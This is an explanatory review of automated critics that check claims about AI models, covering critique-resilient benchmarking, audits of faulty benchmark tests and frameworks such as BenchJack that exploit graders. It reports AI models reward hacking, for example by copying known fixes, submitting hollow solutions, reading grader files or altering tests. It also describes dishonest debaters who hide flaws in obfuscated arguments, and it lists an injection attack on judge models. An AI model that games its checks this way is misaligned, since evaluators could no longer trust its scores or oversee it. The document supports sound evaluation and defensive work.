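# Automated critics that try to refute claims about AI models

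## What an automated critic is and what it can attack

An automated critic is an AI system that tries to show that a claim about an AI model is false. The claim may concern a single answer, a score on a benchmark (a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) or the safety of the model as a whole. Critics are usually language models, often with tools for running code and searching files. Developers and outside testers use them largely because there is too much for people to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, may take thousands of actions on one task. Marro, Yu and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) that people are losing the ability to write reliable answer keys for the mathematics questions that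 still separate the best models.

Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 400 of 500 software tasks, or 80%. Each task starts from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model reads the report and the code as it was before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two groups of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first group fail unless the bug is gone, and tests in the second fail if the patch has broken something else. A task counts as solved when every test passes. The company is invented, but SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard coding benchmark, uses this procedure, as OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

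A critic's target is whatever it attacks, for instance patch number 212 of the 400 that passed. The critic might be a second model that searches for an input that makes patch 212 crash. Such an input would be a witness, a specific piece of evidence of error that someone can check without studying the rest of the work. Marro and colleagues define the idea formally, and their examples include counterexamples to lemmas and failing tests. The adjudicator decides whether the finding is valid, and can be an engineer who runs the patch on that input, or a program. A judge model is a language model that scores outputs or decides whether an attack succeeded. The company might ask one whether the crash is related to the bug in the report.

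### Four places to attack the claim

A critic can start with a single answer, taking one patch that passed the tests and trying to break it. Such patches often have problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had once merged. Some rejections were about style, while others were for patches that left the bug in place or broke other code. The style rejections count against the company's claim only if "solves" means "a maintainer would accept it", but the others count either way.

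METR's reviewers were people, so the study is evidence of how much there was for a critic to find, but not that automated critics can find it. The newest model in the study dated from late 2025, and newer models have not closed the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades larger tasks on criteria for whether a project could merge the code, and the best model listed at its launch in October 2026 scored 45.5%.

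A critic can also attack the tests that graded the patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description, so a correct patch that names the function something else fails. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower because OpenAI picked hard tasks, but the 82 faulty tasks it found are already about a sixth of the benchmark's 500. Faults of this kind lower scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of agents' work on the command line, and scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the repairs.

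Faulty tests can also inflate a model's score. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and within eight months the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. AI agents and experienced engineers then reviewed suspect tasks in a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, then at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that the model passed. The tests for some of these tasks may have checked too little, while for others the model may have met unstated requirements by guessing well or because it had seen the official fix in training.

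The third place a critic can look is the record of the runs, which contains every command the model issued and often its written reasoning. A critic can use it to determine how a model reached an answer that passed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real claim very close to the invented one. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied the official fix from the project's history for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Without credit for those, the score is about 61%.

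Copying the repair is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* defines it in nearly the same way and names solutions on the internet as the most common loophole. A model can do this without disobeying instructions, and the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, does not restrict "cheating" to breaches of explicit rules in the prompt. Whether the instructions forbade copying hardly matters for the company's claim, because a copied patch is no evidence of skill at repairing software either way.

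The practice may be widespread. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI agent read the records of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successes of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max came from retrieving the known fix. This is the coding company Cursor's own study, and the count depends on the agent's accuracy, but scores did fall sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

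Finally, a critic can question or provoke the model outside the test. A critic that acts on a model directly and tries to make it misbehave is an attacker. OpenAI used GPT-5 to extract memorised answers from three other models. GPT-5 had the task, the official repair and the tests, and could adjust its approach over up to 15 turns of conversation. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific detail the other model had revealed. Given only a task's identifying number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and its exact position in the file. This is evidence against the company's sort of claim, because a model that already knows the repair has not shown that it can work one out.

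Attackers can also target conduct. An 80% score doesn't show how the model behaved on the 100 tasks it failed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. They also compared models on a simulated airline help desk. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade against company policy. A finding like this refutes what buyers tend to infer from the 80% score, that the model is fit to work unsupervised, without refuting the score itself.

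### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 40 of the company's 400 passing patches are wrong, so the true score is 72%. The base rate, the share of examined results that have a real fault, is then 10%. A critic examines all 400 and flags 30 of the 40 bad patches, so its recall, the share of real faults it finds, is 75%. It also flags 36 of the 360 sound patches, so its false alarm rate, the share of sound results it wrongly flags, is 10%.

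Only 30 of the critic's 66 flags are right, even though these figures look respectable. Much of the reason is the low base rate of wrong patches. If only 4 of the 400 patches were wrong, the same critic would raise about 43 flags and be right about 3 of them, and an engineer checking all 43 might well give up before finding those 3.

### Critics, graders and reviewers

A grader scores every output against a standard. The test suite in the example is a grader because it gives a verdict on each of the 500 patches. A critic looks for evidence against a claim, and if it finds none, that is not equivalent to a passing grade. A reviewer asked for general comments on patch 212 might praise its structure, suggest a shorter variable name and mention a possible crash in the last line. All of these comments may be useful, but only the crash bears on whether the claim is true. The same language model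 can do any of these jobs, depending on its instructions.

A critic also has to name the actual fault in a wrong answer, whereas a grader only has to mark the answer wrong, even if it does so for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore score models both on whether they call a solution flawed and on whether the error they name matches the one an expert found. They fairly criticize most earlier research for stopping at the yes-or-no verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had separated three tasks: judging whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique that points to the flaw, and judging whether the critique is valid. Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect problems that they did not put into words.

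### History

Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting points. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published in February by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier, a smaller model that recognises offensive text, to check the replies. The classifier marked 3.7% of the replies, 18,444 in all, as offensive. When the team trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, one version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" (for example, "If you were invisible, what would you do?"). In June, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries and showed the critiques to people who were checking the summaries for flaws. With this help, the checkers found about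 50% more flaws. In some summaries, a person had deliberately planted flaws to mislead the checkers, who caught these 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

### One success against many failures

The strongest reading of the company's announcement is that every patch that passed the tests fixes its bug. One crash in patch 212 refutes this if it means that the bug is still there. Fifty failed searches through other patches do not establish it, because the next search might succeed, or a better critic might have succeeded already. Marro and colleagues state the guarantee in the same one-sided form, in which a verified witness means that the answer is wrong but the lack of one means only that the answer has survived scrutiny so far.

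The 80% figure is harder to refute because it is an average, and losing patch 212 only lowers it to 79.8%. A critic needs either many witnesses, which makes its recall and false alarm rate matter a great deal, or a single fault that affects many tasks, such as open access to the project's history. Kirgis and colleagues make a related point about the burden of proof. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, but an evaluator who wants to show how strongly a habit affects the agent's success rate has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

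It is also often feasible to check whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before it, even though confirming that the whole proof is valid may be too much work for anyone. This is why a person or a weaker model might be able to judge work that neither could have produced.

An automated critic only helps where errors leave something small to check. It can help with a wrong sum, for example, but not with a dull essay. It also depends on the adjudicator. Marro and colleagues require one that never upholds an invalid witness, and real adjudicators fall short of that. In the Saunders experiment, the people who had written the misleading summaries, and so were best placed to know their flaws, reviewed the flaws that other people reported in them. They judged only 71% of the reports valid when the people reporting flaws had a model's help, and 73% when they had none.

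Failed attacks are also informative. Perez and colleagues write that if no question draws out a harmful reply, this is evidence that the model is at low risk of giving one to the kind of questions the attacker asked. How low a risk we can infer depends on how many attacks there were, how varied they were and how often the critic finds a fault when one exists.

### What critics are for

People who build and use critics hold four views of their purpose. Marro and colleagues see critics as a replacement for the answer key, so that an answer counts as correct as long as no critic can refute it. Wang and colleagues, like Kirgis and colleagues, want critics to attack the test and the record of the runs before anyone believes a score. Others, following Perez and colleagues, hold that a safety claim deserves belief only after attackers have tested the model itself. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro reflects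 a more modest view, in which critics supply leads and people evaluate them.

These views differ on four questions. Can developers reward a critic for finding faults without teaching it to invent them? Can a critic be independent of the model it attacks, when both may come from the same company or share the same blind spots? How well do critics perform when the right answer is known? How much should we conclude when a capable critic searches hard and finds nothing?

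## The view that an answer counts as correct only while no critic can refute it

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems that took mathematicians months to write. In June 2026 its publisher corrected 135 of the problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). An AI-assisted audit had found the faults in these problems, which made up about 42% of the original set, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* reports.

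Marro and colleagues expect this kind of trouble to get worse as models improve. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", which begins when people can no longer do at least one of four things: write questions that test the best models, confirm a reference answer, assess a whole solution, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. FrontierMath has not fully reached this regime, because although its experts got many problems wrong, people could still repair them with a model's help.

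The proposal is to ask people to judge one alleged error at a time instead of asking them for the answer. They can often do this even when the whole solution is beyond them. If critics search for errors and people rule on what they find, testing can continue after people can no longer write answer keys. An answer then counts as correct until a critic refutes it. This standard is closer to using an answer key than it sounds, because a key is also just somebody's answer that nobody has refuted yet, and many of FrontierMath's problems turned out to contain errors when someone checked them more closely. Marro and colleagues add that benchmarks already rely on imperfect stand-ins for correctness, and that their method at least makes this way of failing explicit and open to audit.

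### What counts as a refutation

The method requires a subject in which people can locate specific mistakes. Marro and colleagues call a subject *witness-admitting* if wrong answers have witnesses, meaning evidence of an error, that someone can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. They don't give a full mathematical definition, but they suggest one for proofs. If a proof is represented as a network of n steps, the effort of confirming an error must grow no faster than the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of the proof would then add only a fixed amount of work for the adjudicator.

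The adjudicator, which the paper calls a verifier, has a limited budget. It can uphold a witness, reject it, or leave it unresolved if the budget runs out before the matter is clear.

A critique consists of a claim and a witness for it, and there are three kinds of claim. An incorrectness claim identifies a specific error in the answer, such as a step that does not follow. An ill-posedness claim identifies a flaw in the question, for instance by giving two readings of it that lead to different answers. An obscurity claim identifies missing steps that make the answer impossible to check within the budget.

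An answer is *critique-resilient* if a given set of critics, working with a given adjudicator and budget, makes no claim of incorrectness or ill-posedness that the adjudicator upholds. This definition leaves out obscurity, but the scoring rules count an upheld obscurity claim as a loss for the model that answered, so a model can lose with a correct answer that it explained badly. This drawback seems acceptable, because otherwise a model could avoid refutation by leaving out steps where it might have gone wrong.

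### How a round works

Each round has a benchmarker and an answerer. The benchmarker writes a question and its own answer to it. Other models may critique the question and the answer, and a single upheld critique removes the question from the test. This stops a model from winning with questions it cannot answer itself.

The answerer then submits an answer or gives up, which counts as a loss. The benchmarker, now acting as the critic, either accepts the answer and loses the round or alleges an error. The two models can argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each. A panel of judge models uninvolved in the round then votes. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands. Otherwise the claim goes to a person, who sees the claim, the witness and the argument. If that person cannot decide, neither model scores.

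One dispute from the experiment concerned an operator (roughly, an infinite matrix) with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … The answer described the square root of the sum of the |λ|² as the operator's trace norm. The critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm for this operator is the sum of the |λ|. The answerer conceded. Five of the six judge models upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer even though it wrote that the critique was valid. Because the judges disagreed, the claim went to a person, who could settle this point by checking the answer's sentence against the definitions of the two norms.

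### From wins and losses to a ranking

With no key, there is also no list of which questions are hard. Marro and colleagues infer difficulty from the results with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the outcomes of their matches:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here β is the strength of the answerer, and α is the strength of the benchmarker, which covers both how hard its questions tend to be and how well it catches errors. δ is how much harder this question is than its author's average question, and is negative if the question is easier. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If β equals α + δ, the answerer has an even chance.

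Suppose an answerer with β = 2 faces a benchmarker with α = 0.5 on a question with δ = 0.3. The difference is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the answerer should win about 77% of such rounds. A weaker answerer with β = −1 has a difference of −1.8 in the same round and should win only 14% of the time. The gap of 3 between the two answerers multiplies the odds of winning by about 20. For display, the team converts strengths to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds by 10, so this gap would be about 520 points.

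A computer fits all the values together to make the recorded wins and losses as probable as possible. It also pulls every value slightly towards zero, because otherwise a question that everybody answered would be rated infinitely easy. Only differences between the values matter, so the team makes the β values sum to zero.

Giving each model a separate score as a critic would be more informative. Marro and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because when an answer survives, the results don't distinguish an easy question from an error the critic missed. A missed error therefore counts as a win for the answerer and raises its β.

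### Eight models on 271 questions

The experiment covered 44 areas of mathematics. Each of eight models had up to five attempts per area to write one valid question. They produced 271 valid questions out of a possible 352. Each question went to the seven other models, for a total of 1,897 rounds.

The answerer gave up in 78 rounds. In the other 1,819, the benchmarker accepted 1,201 answers and contested 618. The judge panels upheld 566 of the critiques unanimously, rejected 10 and split on 44. (These add up to 620, two more than the 618 contested answers, a small discrepancy in the paper.) Answerers won 1,226 rounds and benchmarkers 671. The people who settled the split votes had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and the human labelling took about 90 hours.

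The table lists each model's number of valid questions, the share of its answers that the stronger model GPT-5.4 later judged correct, and its score on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition.

| Model | Valid questions (of 44) | Answers judged correct | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
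| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44 | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 15.7% | 5.8% |

The scores were stable. Scores fitted on part of the questions predicted 92.2% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 64.6% for always guessing that the answerer wins. A smaller rerun with three versions of the instructions ranked the answerers in nearly the same order each time, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means an identical order).

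The ranking of answerers also agreed with results from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. But the eight models fall into two groups with a very large gap between them, which makes high correlations easier to get. A test that put the four strong models above the four weak ones and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76, which lies within the uncertainty range of all three results. The experiment shows that critics can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but it provides little evidence about whether they can distinguish GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Pro, as a benchmark for the best models must.

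Part of the problem is that the questions were too easy. GPT-5.2 asked for the entropy of a well-known map of the torus, a textbook exercise, and the four strong models seldom answered anything wrongly. Better question-writing might fix this. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models set problems for one another. Each model wrote itself instructions for making a hard problem, then wrote the problem, then made it harder. In a trial with four strong models, this process raised the share of failed attempts from 5.1% to 25.0%. Stronger models also set harder problems. Of the problems set by the two newest entrants, 27.6% stumped at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems set by the other models.

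Xu and colleagues do not use critics because every answer in their test is a single mathematical expression, which a program can compare with the problem author's answer. If the two differ, one model decides whether the problem is sound and which of the submitted answers is right. The model's decision then serves as the answer key, and an answer key cannot assess a proof.

### Can a weak adjudicator judge strong models?

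The view depends on people being able to judge models that are better than they are at mathematics. Marro and colleagues could not test this directly, so they used weak models in place of people. They recomputed the rankings with each of the eight models as final adjudicator. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations to the original between 0.98 and 1. On their project page, they infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians will be able to benchmark the next generation of models.

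The test was too easy to support that conclusion. People had decided only 44 claims about answers, so a new final adjudicator could change at most 2.3% of the 1,897 outcomes. Nearly all the wrong answers came from the four weak models, so GPT-3.5 was mostly ruling on mistakes by models closer to its own level. The judges' instructions also said that a concession by the answerer confirms the critique, so when the answerer conceded, the adjudicator only had to notice. Even then, GPT-3.5 got the verdict wrong in the dispute about the trace norm. A harder test would have a weak model rule on subtle errors in a strong model's proof while the strong model keeps defending them.

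For some tasks a program can be the adjudicator, which removes the worry about the adjudicator's competence. In *The Token Games* (2026), two models set each other puzzles written as small programs, and a solution is an input that makes the program return "true". The model that sets a puzzle must also submit a solution, and it loses the round if that solution fails.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* applies the same principle to research mathematics. They chose 68 open problems from a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so no answer key could have existed. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, but in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which according to Epoch AI solved many of these problems.

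Marro and colleagues object to relying on formal proof for three reasons. Much of what people want to test is hard to formalise, the formal statement may not say what its author meant, and a long formal proof written by an AI leaves people trusting the AI. The first two objections are sound, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* itself lists the extra work of formalising a result as a limitation. The third is mistaken because Lean checks a proof of any length in the same mechanical way. People need to trust Lean and read the statement, but they need not trust the model that wrote the proof. Where formal proof is practical, it gives a stronger guarantee than surviving criticism does, and the case for critics is strongest for the many claims where it is not practical.

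### Errors without a usable witness

Critics can't check part of that remainder either, such as essays and policy analysis. Even in mathematics, if an answer asserts that an object exists without constructing it, there may be no short proof that the assertion is false. Marro and colleagues accept this limit. They warn against applying the method to subjects where people disagree about what correctness means, but say it is still useful for other tasks, including the design of algorithms.

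A more awkward case is an error that could be demonstrated, but only by pointing to a flaw that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in debates between two AI systems before a human judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent knows one of them is false but cannot tell which. The paper reports that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them hold is only 37%, yet a critic who challenges any particular step will probably be wrong. If no critic can find the flaw, the answer counts as correct under the rules of critique-resilient benchmarking.

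Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing who has to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and a second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities that the prover cannot show to be unreasonable, and the prover loses. They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. But the method rejects some correct arguments, because an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion does not flip when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

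The obscurity claim of Marro and colleagues is a partial step in this direction, since it lets a critic win without finding an error. But the critic still has to name specific gaps, and an obfuscated argument can contain a false step without leaving any gaps. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the method could give false assurance if models learn to construct errors that a bounded adjudicator misses.

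### Correct according to whom?

Under this definition, correctness depends on the critics, the adjudicator and the budget, so the same answer can be correct in February and incorrect in December. Marro and colleagues regard this as an advantage because evaluators can run stronger critics on the old questions and refit the ranking, whereas people have to write new questions for an ordinary benchmark once models have mastered it. This argument works well for rankings, which people expect to change, but it is less help to an engineer who wants to know today whether a calculation is safe to build on.

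The definition also allows two contradictory answers to be correct at once. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it found 160 pairs, or 4.2%, that could not both be true. At least one answer in each of these pairs had an error that its critic missed. "Unrefuted" would be a more accurate word for the surviving answers than "correct".

The choice of critic mattered a good deal in the experiment. The definition allows for a set of critics, but each answer faced only one, the model that had written the question. More critics per answer would presumably have caught some of the 160.

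GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques, and Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. The rate was 95% even for GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly. But these rates appear to cover only errors that a critic alleged, so they would not show how many the critics missed. The paper also reports an F1 score for each critic, which normally falls with both false alarms and misses. Every score is almost exactly what the agreement rate would give if the critic had missed nothing, and it is hard to believe that GPT-3.5 did so. The agreement rates are better evidence that the critics seldom raised false alarms than that they found most of the errors.

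Contradictory answers were most common in pairs that included GPT-3.5, at 14.5% to 18.3%. Among the four strong models the rate was 0% to 0.4%, which Marro and colleagues take as a sign that critics will miss fewer errors as models improve. They may be right, since those models answered nearly all of these questions correctly. But the comparison can't find an error that both models make, because their answers then agree, and GPT-5.4 may make the same error. The test by Xu and colleagues has a similar gap, because its verifying model is used only after at least one solver has disagreed with the author. Running stronger critics on old answers will expose a shared error only if the new critics do not make it too.

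## The view that the test and its runs must be attacked before a score is believed

Most benchmarks still have an answer key or a program that checks answers, and some researchers think critics should attack the key or program before they attack any answer. A score is evidence of skill only if a model without the skill would have scored lower. If an agent that solves nothing can get 80%, a model's 80% is not evidence of skill until somebody checks how the model got it.

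People who hold this view disagree about when to check. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be secure by design, so they attack the test before any model takes it. Others search the records of the runs afterwards.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack, the critic that Wang and colleagues built, consists of a coding agent and a program that leads the agent through a three-stage audit. In the first stage, reconnaissance, the agent installs the benchmark, lists every task, and identifies the script that starts an evaluation, the location of the scoring code and the environment the tested model will run in. The agent's main aim is to find each point where the evaluator reads something that the tested model could have changed.

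The second stage is the flaw scan. Wang and colleagues sorted the mistakes behind reported cases of reward hacking into eight classes. The agent searches the benchmark's code for each class in turn and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Simple scanning programs help find the mechanical patterns but miss many errors of logic.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
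|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the evaluator share an environment, so the model can interfere with the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference solution, on disk or online |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text from the model as if it were trusted code |
| Injection into a judge model | A judge model may obey instructions that an answer contains |
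| Weak string matching | The grader looks for words that a wrong answer can also contain |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than what the task asks for |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator accepts a result that the model could have written itself |
| Excessive permissions | The model has powers that the task does not require |

A flaw in the code may be harmless, so in the third stage the agent writes an exploit, a procedure that earns the benchmark's score without solving its tasks. The agent runs the exploit and keeps improving it to cover as many tasks as possible. A sceptic can then run the exploit and look at the score without following the argument about the flaw.

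An exploit is fair if it goes through the benchmark's official entry point, uses a default or minimal agent with no tricks prepared in advance, and relies only on information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Without these rules, anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer could get 100% by editing the score file, which would show only that the person was dishonest.

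Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks covering software repair, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It found 219 flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes quite different tasks. The exploit worked on one group of them, and the overall rate stayed below 90%.

A few flaws that affect whole benchmarks account for these scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs its tests in the same container as the model's patch and accepts the results, although the patch can alter them. Poor isolation and the acceptance of untrusted output had the largest effect, because the same exploit works on every task. Many of the other flaws affect only one task and hardly change the overall score.

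The exploits don't show how any published score came about, because a benchmark that is completely open to cheating can still give a true score to a model that doesn't cheat. BenchJack's agent reads the benchmark's source code in order to break it, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation would have to come across the weakness and then use it. Some models do this. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hacked the reward unprompted in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

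### Contradictions inside a task

Many faulty tests involve no cheating. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic called BenchGuard that looks for contradictions among the four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment. A model reads all four at once and checks each against the others. If a single repair would remove two findings, it treats them as having the same cause and merges them. It reports the resulting findings with the lines of code that support each one, and an expert decides which are real.

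This view rests on a plausible explanation of why test authors miss their own mistakes. Someone who writes a reference solution tends to forget how many choices went into it, and leaves them out of the instruction. Other reviewers may also miss the omission if they check each part separately and each looks reasonable.

The creators of ScienceAgentBench and nine subject experts reviewed its 102 data-analysis tasks in several rounds, but BenchGuard's audit still found 12 defects that the creators confirmed. One task requires an ordered list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text, but the grading script checks for drug names, such as "Foscarnet". A model that follows the instruction exactly will fail, so the test understates what it can do. In another task, the instruction specifies one data file and the reference solution reads a different one.

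The audit itself found those 12 defects, so they can't show how much it missed. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and the team split these revisions into 24 issues. Five models audited the 50 tasks. At least one of them exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), and the whole audit cost $14.38.

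The 83.3% depends on pooling the findings of all five models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13 issues (54.2%), and only 11 were matched by three or more models. The pool also contained 383 findings, many of them duplicates, which somebody has to sort through. That seems worth the effort, because Tu and colleagues went through all the findings that matched no expert revision in less than an hour, and some of them were probably real defects. For instance, all five models noticed that one reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions, and the experts had not flagged this.

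A much larger audit suggests that such faults are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major issues, defined as those that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading often depends on judge models and elaborate scoring guides.

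People checked 56 of the major findings, which came from 12 leading benchmarks, and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. If the same accuracy holds for the rest, the share of tasks with a major fault is closer to a fifth than a quarter. The audit also has some independent support. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs for 21 issues without seeing the audit, and the agent found 14 of them.

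Leaving out the flagged tasks raised the average score by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, so the flagged faults seem to have lowered scores more than they raised them. But scores would also rise if the agent had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones, which would be more likely where it could see that other models had failed them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested whether those failures explained the extra findings and concluded that they did not.

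### Tasks that a model can pass without solving them

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told models to pass each task's checks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked exploitable. A second, more thorough round of attacks, with a judge model and some manual checks, confirmed 331 of them, or about 18% of all the tasks collected.

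The resulting dataset contains 3,632 successful exploit runs. In 2,243 of them, the model submitted a hollow solution, which passed every test but contained no real logic. In other runs, it made up the expected output or read the answer from the grader's files. Unlike the main exploits BenchJack found, each of these exploits depends on one task's checks, so a maintainer can't remove them all with one change to the benchmark's machinery.

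In a later paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a team with many of the same members, found a higher total of 409 exploitable tasks among the same 1,860. These include 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas Terminal Wrench had included 14 of those 89.

Any such count also depends on which model is attacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had two models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 22.4% of them with a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A benchmark that looks fairly safe today may therefore look much worse next year, even if it hasn't changed.

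Rajan ran every patch alongside the official fix. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen any of the official fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be the official fix. Repairing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests. A count that relies on a judge model to recognise cheating could mistake some of these repairs for exploits. The 57.8% figure is also imperfect, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be acceptable. The difference showed up on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks.

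### Repairing the test

Wang and colleagues used the exploits to repair benchmarks by pairing BenchJack with a second agent that patches the benchmark after each successful attack. Almost every patch stopped the exploit it was written for, but BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the patched benchmarks again. Only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero. These four had done best in the single round, so the result is weak evidence about the others. When the model and the evaluator run in the same process, they think patches will not help and the benchmark needs a redesign.

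A zero also means only that BenchJack found nothing more, and future models may be better attackers. Zeng and colleagues tried to prepare for that by having a weaker model harden tests against stronger ones. They first moved the grading into a separate environment and copied in only the tested model's finished output. A model then attacked the grader, with the advantage of reading the grader's code, and another model repaired the flaws the attack exposed.

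A repair counts only if it passes three checks. A reviewing model must confirm that the repair has not weakened the test or changed what the task requires, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh model must still be able to solve the task from the original instruction.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a fairly weak model, hardened 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench in this way. This reduced the much stronger Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 69.9% of attempts to 12.1%. Its success rate without cheating fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%. Many benchmarks publish their graders, so the 63.1% figure may often be the relevant one.

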